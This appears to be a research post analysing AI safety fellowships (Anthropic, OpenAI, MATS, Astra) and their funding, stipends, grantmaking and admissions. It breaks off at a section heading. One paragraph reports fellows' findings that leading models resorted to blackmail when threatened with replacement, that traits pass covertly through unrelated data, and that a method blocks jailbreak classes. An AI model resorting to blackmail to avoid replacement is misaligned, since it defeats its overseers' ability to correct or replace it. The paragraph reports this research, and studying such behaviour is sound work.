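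In December 2024 Anthropic invited applications for a pilot fellowship in which fellows would collaborate full-time with its researchers. Those researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before the pilot. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months, starting in mid-March 2025. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, though anyone could apply. Anthropic didn't promise a second cohort.

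It now runs several cohorts a year, and the terms have changed:

| | Pilot, March 2025 | May 2026 cohort | January 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Fellows | 10–15 planned | No figure found | No figure found |
| Weekly stipend | No figure found | $3,850 | $3,850 |
| Monthly computing budget | No figure found | About $15,000 | About $15,000 |
| Tracks | Safety | Safety, with a separate security program | Five, including reinforcement learning |

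Anthropic hasn't published the size of each cohort, but in its call for the January 2027 cohort it reported a total of more than 200 fellows since early 2025, or about 120 a year. MATS took 218 fellows in its summer 2025 and summer 2026 cohorts alone. Based on Zurek's forecast for all fellowships in 2026, Anthropic probably trains about one fellow in twenty.

Mentors pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one to develop with its mentor. Fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely. They must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. Most of their research uses open-source models and public interfaces.

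The early results were good. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer from the company. The share who joined may be lower, since some may have declined. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) attributes the 80% figure to the first cohort. In a cohort of 10 to 15, that would be roughly 8 to 12 fellows. Anthropic's goal for the pilot had been for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

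In the latest figures, which cover many more people, over 65% of the 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% have joined Anthropic to work on AI safety. The rate may have dropped from 80% to 65% only because some fellows have barely started and "published" is a stricter test than "produced". If 40 of the 200 were too new to have published anything, the rate among the rest would be about 81%. Alternatively, the program may have become less productive as it grew. Anthropic would have to publish results by cohort to show which explanation is right.

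Some of the fellows' research has been influential. In one project, they found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated data. A model that favored owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. In another project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. In a third, fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic used it in its products. People who can get into such a program might well have published good research without it, and Anthropic has no comparison group.

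By Rumage's estimate, a fellow's stipend is a little more than $65,000 over four months, and the computing budget is $60,000. At those rates, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, not counting offices or mentors' salaries. That is slightly more than the $23.6 million that Open Philanthropy awarded MATS for two years.

### How much of the program is still safety training?

In January 2026, Anthropic still described the program as a way to accelerate AI safety research. It had added a parallel security program on using AI to defend code and infrastructure. By June there were five tracks, with the addition of reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems, and economics and societal impacts. Anthropic said the safety fellowship had succeeded, so the company was "expanding it across teams".

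Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks, called environments. Fellows on this track may build environments for safety-related tasks, but may also build ones that make Claude more capable in their own fields. The projects in machine-learning systems have even less to do with safety. According to ICT Frame's *Anthropic Launches 2026 Fellows Program*, they include simulating the chips that run AI models, speeding up the supply of training data and debugging training runs.

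Anthropic calls some of these projects "capabilities-focused". Constellation supports the fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows directly. All fellows apply through the same form, although Anthropic plans to separate the applications. Until then, it asks applicants which track they prefer but considers everyone for every track by default, so someone who applies to work on safety could get an offer to work on something else.

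Anthropic has also changed what it asks of applicants. In January it wanted people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" who hoped to move into full-time safety research. When it later advertised the reinforcement learning track, it wanted people who cared about making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole" and were excited to move into AI research in general.

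Anthropic hasn't said how many fellows are on each track, but its lists of potential mentors allow a very rough estimate. Excluding economics, for which no mentors are named, 17 of the 26 people listed work on safety or security and nine on reinforcement learning or systems. If each mentor took the same number of fellows, about a third would be on the two newer technical tracks. The lists are incomplete and come from different months, and some reinforcement learning projects concern safety. Most of the program is therefore probably still safety training, but the number of Anthropic fellows no longer measures how many people are entering AI safety.

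One argument for counting them all is that the skills transfer. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering because safety researchers need it, and a fellow who spends four months on training environments could later use them to study how models learn to misbehave. But ARENA's participants learn on exercises, while some of Anthropic's fellows would be improving a commercial model. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely should count that as a harm.

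Two newer programs pay much more. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, from January to May 2027. Fellows will write hard test questions and build training environments in their own fields, using Anthropic's internal evaluation tools. The work may improve a model's judgment on questions that matter for safety, but its main purpose is to make Claude better at reasoning.

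The Anthropic Residency is closer to safety training and is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-month resident will cost Anthropic $175,000 to $250,000 in pay alone. Arkose, which tried to interest similar people through a half-hour call, closed for lack of $200,000. Unlike a phone call, the residency also gives people time to study, so it may persuade some who would have ignored Arkose's emails.

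### OpenAI's pilot and what other companies contribute

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot for outside researchers. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor. Each should produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI models).

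OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, alongside fellows from other programs. OpenAI gives them credits to use its models through the public interface but no access to its internal systems. They can publish more easily because they see few company secrets, but they can't examine how OpenAI trained a model or study models that only its staff can use.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced how many people it accepted or what they are working on. Constellation lists two OpenAI researchers, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, as mentors through the company's fellowship. The pilot is only about half over, so it is too early to judge its results.

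It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has an equivalent fellowship. Its best-documented contribution to training is that some of its researchers mentor MATS fellows.

Company money also reaches independent organizations, but mostly in exchange for something. Apart had money from companies in 2025 that it could spend only on particular research projects. Constellation handles recruitment for Anthropic's fellowship and fields applicants' questions for OpenAI's, and it provides workspace for both. The companies presumably pay for this, although no amounts are public. Constellation also runs Astra, so trouble there could disrupt three fellowships at once, even though three different organizations are responsible for them. No general support grant from an AI company to a training program, comparable to the one MATS got from Open Philanthropy, appears to be on record. (Donations that company employees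 make from their own money are a different matter.)

### How the pay compares

| Program | Stipend per month | Computing per month | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | About $16,700 | About $15,000 | 4 months |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No figure found | No figure found | Nearly 5 months |
| Astra | $8,400 | About $15,000, for empirical research | 5 months |
| MATS, January 2027 | $6,400, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000, on technical tracks | 12 weeks |
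| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning | $25,000–$41,750 | No figure found | 4 months |
| Anthropic Residency | About $29,000–$42,000 | Own budget, no figure found | 6 weeks to 6 months |

Anthropic pays its fellows about twice as much as Astra does. Its stipend is about $96 an hour, against $40 at MATS, though MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London closes part of that gap. The computing budgets are nearly the same. Independent programs with a large funder can now match a company's computing budget, but smaller programs such as AI Safety Camp can't. The plan for its twelfth edition allowed up to $1,000 per project for computing and tools together.

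The difference in pay probably matters little to a recent graduate. When MATS surveyed former scholars in 2023, most said they would have attended for much less than it paid. Pay matters more to an engineer with a mortgage, who may be able to afford Anthropic's program but not Astra's. Anthropic designed its pilot for such people, although USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) now recommends the program to students graduating in December.

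A charity that has to cut its stipends now risks losing applicants to better-paid company fellowships. MATS didn't face this risk when it cut stipends in 2023, before Anthropic's fellowship existed. MATS, Astra and Anthropic now all recruit in autumn for programs that start in January, so an applicant with a reduced offer may also have a much better-paid one. If the best applicants choose company programs whenever grants run short, a bust could lower the quality of an independent cohort as well as its size.

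### Does company money make training more stable?

Company money helped in 2025, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, Apart was cutting staff and Arkose was closing. None of this affected Anthropic's ability to pay its fellows. A field with several unrelated sources of money should have fewer years in which they all run short at once.

The pilot helped only to a limited extent because it had at most 15 places, fewer than a single ARENA cohort, and offered only full-time research placements. Anthropic's program does not replace weekend hackathons or part-time camps, where people find out whether they like the work before they leave a job. Companies can hire people who attended those hackathons and camps without funding the programs.

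The fellowship is one of Anthropic's smaller training commitments. In *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), Anthropic promises an initial $150 million to place 1,000 people in American nonprofits for a year to help those organizations use AI. In *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), it commits $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 so that large businesses can use Claude. The first cohorts come from firms such as Deloitte and Morgan Stanley. The estimated $25 million for all 200 safety fellows is a tenth of the $250 million promised to these two programs. Anthropic has announced a total budget for each program but not for the safety fellowship, and it has opened fellowship applications only one or two cohorts ahead.

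Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*. Shareholders may press the company to control costs, but cancelling the fellowship would save little compared with trimming the larger programs.

A change of priorities is a more likely threat, and OpenAI's record shows it can come quickly. In mid-2023 the company created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. It closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024 when its leader left, and a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes all three closures and connects the first two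 with the leaders' departures, but doesn't mention a shortage of money. Jan Leike, one of the superalignment leaders, is now a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows.

This is indirect evidence about fellowships, because a company can close an internal team and keep paying outsiders, as OpenAI roughly did when it announced its fellowship two months after disbanding its Mission Alignment team. But a team promised four years of computing lasted less than one year, so a pilot with no promised second round has little protection against being cut. Company safety work may also depend on a few senior people who care about it. Training programs run by charities have the same weakness, as AI Safety Camp's reliance on Ellen shows, but outsiders can see a charity's appeal for money and try to help.

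OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported on the closed teams. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) also notes the growing scrutiny of how AI companies manage risk. The program must have taken weeks to arrange, so it can't have been a reaction to the published article. But the reporters had contacted OpenAI beforehand, so the company could have chosen the announcement date with the article in mind. If a fellowship exists partly to help a company's reputation, the company might stop funding it when the criticism ends.

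A company's fortunes probably affect its fellowship most strongly through hiring. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, the company spends about $360,000 on stipends and computing for each person it hires, and it has seen each of them work for four months. Rumage reports that some AI companies offer top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so Anthropic has good reason to continue the fellowship while it needs more researchers, but would have much less reason if it stopped hiring.

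Anthropic could also start wanting different people. It explains the residency by saying that as models improve, the valuable skills are increasingly framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior people often do well already. If this is right, the company may need fewer beginners even while its research grows. It would then have to decide whether training them was still worth its mentors' time, whereas a charity might continue for the field's sake.

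If Anthropic ended the fellowship, a charity would need about $4.9 million a year to keep its 120 annual places, based on MATS's cost per additional fellow. Coefficient Giving could afford that. The mentors would be harder to replace, because they would still work at Anthropic and might no longer be allowed to spend hours each week on other people's projects. Outside money can therefore protect the field from part of this risk, but only if some mentors work elsewhere.

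### Who chooses the research, and who employs the graduates

A company that pays for training also influences what newcomers learn to work on. Anthropic's fellows study questions that match the company's research priorities, such as how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI's priority areas include privacy and preventing misuse, work that would also help it sell its products. Neither company has an obvious reason to pay for research on whether governments should halt its work, and AI Safety Camp's Stop/Pause projects would be an odd fit for either program. People tend to stay with the methods they learn first, so this influence could last for years after a four-month fellowship.

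The fellows' published work is evidence against the crudest version of this worry, that the company wants only flattering results. Such a company would probably not have advertised research in which leading models resort to blackmail. But outsiders cannot see the projects that mentors decided not to pitch.

Independent programs are subject to such influence too. In MATS's Anthropic stream, Anthropic researchers pitch the projects, much as they do in the company's own program. At Astra, three of the 11 mentors for empirical research take part through company fellowships. Of Astra's 34 mentors in strategy and governance, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, so the field's largest funder also helps choose what fellows study. But Astra's fellows can move on to new organizations more easily than fellows in company programs can. Two participants in its first cohort worked on a scenario that became *AI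 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop, and then co-founded the AI Futures Project.

Someone could test for steering by comparing research topics across programs. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* already sorts projects from MATS, AI Safety Camp and two other independent programs by theme. Adding the companies' projects would show which topics the companies leave out. The MATS streams led by company staff would be worth separating, since they may resemble the company programs more than they resemble the rest of MATS.

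The other complaint is that companies keep the people they train. More than 70 fellows have joined Anthropic, a lot for a field that had roughly 500 technical researchers in early 2024. Over 40% of fellows had received offers by January 2026, and over 35% have joined, so most fellows who get an offer probably accept. A nonprofit that wants to hire a fellow has to compete with a company that has already worked with them and pays much better.

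In the companies' defense, people who complete training programs need jobs. At Holton's figure of $80,000 a year per researcher, supporting the 70 who joined Anthropic would cost charitable funders $5.6 million a year. Companies also employ many of the people best able to teach this research. In January 2026, Anthropic named 15 potential mentors for its safety track alone, about as many as MATS had in total in summer 2023.

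The strength of the complaint depends on what those 70 people would otherwise have done. If most would have taken ordinary technology jobs, Anthropic has added safety researchers without using charitable money. But if most would have gone to nonprofits or government, it has drawn them away from organizations that scrutinize AI companies, including Anthropic. Constellation, which handles applications for both Anthropic's fellowship and its own, could help find out by tracking people who narrowly missed a place at Anthropic to see how many still went into safety work, and for which employers.

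## The expansion of 2026

Company fellowships account for only a small part of this year's growth in training. Independent programs have expanded, new ones have opened, and Coefficient Giving has been making larger grants. Anthropic's stock market listing in November could eventually bring in far more money, but many of its employees can't give away most of their shares until next spring.

### How many people are training

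The forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 seems to come from Kairos and Constellation, which published it in the spring. They counted about 20 research fellowships but didn't list how many people each would take. Zurek repeats the figure without adding a separate count. The forecast is therefore an informed guess, made before the summer and autumn cohorts began.

The guess implies an average of 100 to 125 fellows per program, which is high. MATS could train up to 360 if each of its three 2026 cohorts had 120 fellows, and Anthropic trains about 120 a year. The other 18 or so programs would still have to average between 84 and 112. That is plausible only if several of them are large, which probably means part-time and remote. Anyone who completed two fellowships in the year would also be counted twice. The number of people ready for full-time research could be well below 2,000.

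Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for earlier years. If every fellowship had grown by 22% in the past year, as MATS's summer cohort did, the field would have had about 1,600 to 2,000 fellows in 2025. The true number was probably lower, because some of this year's places are in new programs such as OpenAI's. However, AI Safety Camp ran slightly fewer projects this year than in 2025.

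### Who paid for the growth

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Training programs benefit mostly indirectly, because the money funds the organizations that hire their graduates. A separate team funds the programs themselves. Coefficient Giving's total giving across all causes grew by over 50% in 2025, and the amount from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

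Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a total for 2026, but its individual grants have become much larger. Of all the grants above $20 million it has made to reduce global catastrophic risks, most date from this year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The largest for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about as much as Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it funds to plan bigger budgets for computing and salaries, so some of the new money will increase spending per researcher instead of adding researchers.

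Other funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The forum post *ai safety funder bulletin* doubles that increase to estimate about $354 million for the full year. The estimate will be too high if Longview made an unusual number of large grants in the spring. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year.

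Part of this growth depends on donations that are expected but have not yet been made. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are speeding up their giving because they expect much more philanthropy in the coming years. They want to fund good projects now and create larger ones for future donors to support. Reid is writing about global health, but Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a similar reason in July for expecting the whole organization to grow. If new donors give less than Coefficient Giving expects, programs that grew in 2026 may find that their main funder has already spent more of its capital and that no other donors are sharing the cost.

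### Anthropic's listing: what donors have promised and what they can give

In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimated that $40 billion a year in giving depended on two stock listings. Anthropic has since completed one of them, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised about $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the shares, worth roughly $2 billion, so the listing itself gave potential donors little cash.

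The promised money comes in four parts, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) treats separately. The values below use the offering price, and the two employee figures start from TechCrunch estimates.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Main obstacle to a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has announced no timetable |
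| Shares pledged by employees | About $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match on those shares | About $46 billion | Employees have to donate first |
| Founders' pledges | About $112 billion | Founders can change their minds, and sale restrictions last up to a year |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching program. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee.

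Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal stake. In its securities filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. They have less reason than most founders to keep their shares, though. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the group's controlling vote is cast (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

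Some Anthropic employees already have cash. In February, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, although buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. There is no public count of how much of the proceeds went to charity.

Anthropic's own commitments so far have mostly been for purposes other than AI safety training, including $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and the $150 million for Claude Corps. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

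Restrictions on most shareholders last up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, though they could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. MATS's two-year grant appears to end in the same month. A January program normally applies for funding the previous April or May, so the first winter cohort that could safely count on gifts from these shares is the one starting in January 2028. The gifts could take longer to reach programs if employees use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose recipients later, with no minimum yearly payout.

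The value of the pledges also changes daily with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50. Five days after the debut, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that they had dropped below the offering price. They closed at $82.79 on 25 November and at $111.78 on 2 December, according to Lee (2026) in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*. Over that week, the total of the first three amounts in the table rose from about $136 billion to $184 billion. The $48 billion increase is about six times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

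The donors also could not turn all these shares into cash at the quoted price. By Lee's count, about 1.13 billion shares trade publicly, or 8.6% of the total. The founders have pledged about 1.35 billion, and the Public Benefit Fund holds another 847 million. More shares will become tradable as restrictions end, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that the extra supply could lower the price over the next year. Donors who wait for the restrictions to end may be selling at the same time as other shareholders.

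It is even less clear how much would go to AI safety. Anthropic has said its fund may give money directly to particular groups of people, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written mostly about inequality when explaining the founders' pledge. But even a tiny share would change the finances of training programs. One percent of employees' own pledged shares would be worth about $200 million at the offering price, enough to fund 40 fellowship cohorts of 120 people at MATS's cost per additional fellow.

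### Too few people to evaluate grants

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants. Together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell thinks they often pass over promising projects because they lack the time to look at them.

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three investigators for its technical safety grants. They had over $140 million to give that year, or about $47 million each. To spend that much, an investigator would have to approve more than 230 requests the size of Arkose's, nearly one every working day, but only two awards the size of MATS's. Investigators with too little time to give the money out in small grants will therefore tend to make large ones to groups they already know, even if some small grants would do more good per dollar.

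Some evidence suggests that more staff would help. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled between 2024 and 2025, and its grants grew slightly faster. Hazell judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had been missing good proposals in 2024 because it had too few people to assess them. However, Hazell's judgment is a former insider's impression, and most of the funded research is too recent to know how useful it was.

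Hiring is slow because few candidates have both a good understanding of AI safety and long professional experience. A grantmaker told Zurek that it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn, because senior safety people are often more useful in their current jobs and experienced outsiders don't always turn out well. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Zurek guesses that growing much faster would lower the quality of their decisions.

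Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, which should help organizers who need an answer before they send offers. It helps less if an organizer has no record with the funder, because a quick decision on an unfamiliar program is more likely to be a rejection. Some people in the field would rather offer prizes for specified technical advances, because judges can check a result more easily than they can predict one. Prizes work better for well-defined research problems than for fellowships, which have to pay for rent and stipends months before there are any results to judge.

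### How this boom differs from 2022

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wealth | A Facebook fortune and a cryptocurrency exchange | Mainly the same Facebook fortune, with Anthropic shares expected |
| Legal risk of returning grants | Serious for anyone FTX had paid | Low |
| Concentration | Two dominant funders, one of which failed | Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of philanthropic money |
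| Exposure to one company | FTX's survival | Growing exposure to Anthropic's share price |
| Strength of promises | Announced awards that FTX couldn't honor | Company fund already holds shares, but founders can revoke pledges |

The two booms differ most in legal risk. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that employees' gifts of shares they had legitimately earned would be safe from clawbacks like those after FTX, even if the whole industry collapsed. This seems right for nearly all donors. A creditor might challenge a gift from someone who was already insolvent, but a later fall in the share price gives nobody a claim on the charity.

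Anthropic also has a large business behind its shares, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Today's main funders have made longer commitments than the Future Fund usually did. Coefficient Giving gave MATS and Kairos two years of funding each, so a fall in the market wouldn't immediately stop their next cohorts.

But Anthropic's costs are largely fixed. Lee puts its non-cancellable computing commitments at $498 billion, more than seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If growth slowed, the company would still have to pay, and its shares could fall a long way.

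Austin Chen of Manifund asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely a crash was, meaning a fall of something like 80% in the leading AI companies' value or revenue within two years (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). One person reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. The estimate is casual, but 10% is high enough that a program signing a three-year lease should consider the risk.

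An 80% fall from the offering price would leave the founders' pledges worth about $22 billion and the other three amounts about $27 billion. Either sum would still far exceed anything AI safety has received before, so a crash wouldn't necessarily leave the field poorer than it is now. But it would hurt programs that had hired staff and promised places expecting much higher prices, as Apart was hurt in 2025 after planning for funding to keep rising.

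A crash would probably also hit several funders at once. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF directs, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, have much of their wealth in AI. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic but moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. A program with five funders is better protected than a program with one if a single grantmaker changes its mind, but much less so if the shares they all hold fall in value. Something similar happened in 2022, when Meta's falling share price shrank Open Philanthropy's capital and FTX failed.

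One of Chen's commenters suggested that a shortage might matter less after a crash, because AI progress would have slowed and made safety work less urgent. That could be true overall, but a fellowship would still have to pay its staff.

Donors might also want to fund similar work. Many Anthropic employees share a view of AI risk with the organizations they would support. Transformer expects money to go to technical research and practical governance, and doubts that much will reach groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development. Training programs could therefore have many places for technical research, while AI Safety Camp's Stop/Pause teams would still have to find other funders. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its independence. A fellowship that trains people to evaluate Anthropic's models would have to decide whether it needs a similar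 rule.

The pledges may weaken over time. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warns that donors' values can drift, and David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, says very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Callahan still expects the founders to follow through eventually, but a donation that arrives in ten years does little for a program planning its next cohort.

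### Should new money pay for more research fellowships?

Kairos and Constellation think the field now needs generalists, their term for program managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders, more than it needs additional researchers. By their count, about seven fellowships train people for work outside research, with around 300 places in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more in research fellowships.

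Their main evidence is that a research opening often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an opening for a generalist may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the basic requirements. They base this on two years of running training programs and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They also say that a would-be researcher gains a credential from each training program, while a capable organizer has no such path and so may become a mediocre researcher instead.

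In response, the two organizations created the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 people, scheduled to run from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents work from Constellation's offices. They spend the first weeks proposing projects and then carry one out with a budget. A project might be a conference, a recruiting service for small organizations, or a fund that pays for researchers' computing. Some residents can continue for another three months with a stipend and housing.

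The organizers hope to place most of the residents who want jobs within a year, so the residency can't be fairly judged until August 2027. It is much smaller than the research fellowships, but Kairos and Constellation estimate that existing programs lead to only 5 to 10 hires of field-building generalists a year. Even a cohort of 15 could roughly double that number if it met its goal.

The argument calls for some caution because Kairos and Constellation run programs for the people they say are missing. The shortage may also partly reflect how employers define a suitable candidate, since many want someone who already knows AI safety well. Replying to a similar claim by Zurek, a reader objected that environmental, labor and religious movements have trained organizers for decades, so AI safety groups may be looking in the wrong places. If a good organizer from another movement can learn enough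 about AI safety on the job, employers could recruit more widely. A residency is more useful if that learning takes months and no employer wants to pay for that time.

Zurek thinks some new research programs would still be valuable if they trained more senior people or filled particular gaps, such as AI security. But Zurek also found that, although many existing fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, many admit fewer people than they have room for. Another grant wouldn't add fellows to those programs unless the organizers changed their admission criteria or found better applicants.

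Coefficient Giving is putting some of its effort into new organizations through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to take on unsolved AI safety problems that nobody is currently responsible for. These organizations could employ some of this year's fellows, but they will also need the managers and operations staff that Kairos and Constellation say are hard to find. Without those hires, an organization with two years of money may still be unable to take on the researchers it planned for.

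## Who gets in when budgets swing

When money is short, a training program may offer fewer places, pay smaller stipends, send its offers late or spend less staff time on each application. Each of these changes keeps out different people, and nobody has measured most of the effects directly.

### Fewer places, and places left empty

Fellowships are hard to get into even in good years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives acceptance rates below 3%, based on Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, estimates its rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). In summer 2022, it accepted about a third.

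These acceptance rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programs at once. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten fellowships with 30 places each. Each fellowship accepts 3% of them, but if nobody takes two places, 30% of the applicants get in somewhere.

Growth hasn't made programs noticeably easier to get into. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, but its rough guess is that acceptance rates across the field barely changed, because interest grew just as fast. MATS had 1,454 completed applications for 98 places in summer 2025, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). That was enough places for 6.7% of applications, a slightly higher share than a year later.

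When a program loses places, it turns away the people just above the old cutoff. At MATS in summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people they were interested in, and 63 of them ended up on the waiting list. A smaller budget would have put more of them on that list.

Many fellowships, though, don't fill the places they already have. Zurek found that at least a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships left places unfilled, even though most of these had plenty of applications. Perhaps too few applicants met the basic requirements.

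MATS was in a different position in winter 2024–25, when it expected to take 80 scholars but 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223. It wouldn't have wanted all of those mentors, but it could clearly have used more money. Whether money is the limit depends on the program. A program with a waiting list and willing mentors can turn a grant into places fairly quickly, while one with empty places needs better applicants or a lower bar. Even then, money may be part of the problem if a low stipend or a late call for applications kept good people from applying.

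### Smaller stipends

A lower stipend mostly deters people who have a salary to give up, dependents to support or no savings, and surveys of past participants miss the people who were deterred. When MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, but fewer than half of the alumni answered.

Those 30% may also be the people who needed the program least, since someone willing to do months of unpaid research would probably have tried to enter the field anyway. A stipend cut could therefore leave a cohort looking just as strong while the program makes less difference to its members' careers.

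Pivotal's advice to applicants, which is to estimate the expected value of applying, shows why the same cut affects people differently. Applicants add the stipend to the value of the experience, subtract the income they would give up, and multiply the result by their chance of getting in. They then add £10 for what they learn by applying and subtract the value of the time spent.

Pivotal gives two fictional examples. A student with a 2% chance of getting in spends £80 worth of time applying. If accepted, the student would give up £3,000 of part-time income for a £7,500 stipend and an experience worth £8,000. An early-career professional with a 10% chance spends £180 worth of time applying, and would give up £16,000 for a senior fellow's stipend of £9,500 and an experience worth £10,000. Both come out £180 ahead on average. If both stipends were cut by a quarter, as MATS did with its own in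 2023, the student would still gain £143 on average by applying, but the professional would lose £58.

Few people make this calculation, and its inputs are guesses. There is little direct evidence either way, because neither MATS nor AI Safety Camp seems to have published how its applicant mix changed when it limited stipends.

MATS could learn more about whether stipends matter to mid-career people by checking whether their share of applications rose when it increased the stipend from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 in January 2027. The January program is also longer and runs in a different season, so the stipend might not be the only cause of any change.

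### Late offers

Late offers exclude people who can't start quickly because they need a visa, have to give notice at work or look after children. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which analyzes rejection letters from more than 20 organizations, puts people stopped by visas, location, funding or timing in a separate group because their obstacle is unrelated to ability.

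The best figure is still from ARENA, which lost eight of the 35 people it selected for summer 2026. But ARENA had no known funding delay that season, and it gave six weeks' notice, which well-funded programs don't always exceed by much. OpenAI promised its fellows about seven weeks. Pivotal closed applications on 3 May for a program that began on 29 June, so its fellows had at most eight weeks to prepare, and a grant that arrived a month late would halve that time.

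Late offers also affect people who could come at short notice. A commenter on Pivotal's post pointed out that when offers arrive at different times, applicants must either accept the first one or turn it down and hope for a better one. Applicants with rent due and no savings will probably take the first offer because they can't afford to wait. No program seems to have published how many people declined a place because the offer came too late.

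### Less time to read applications

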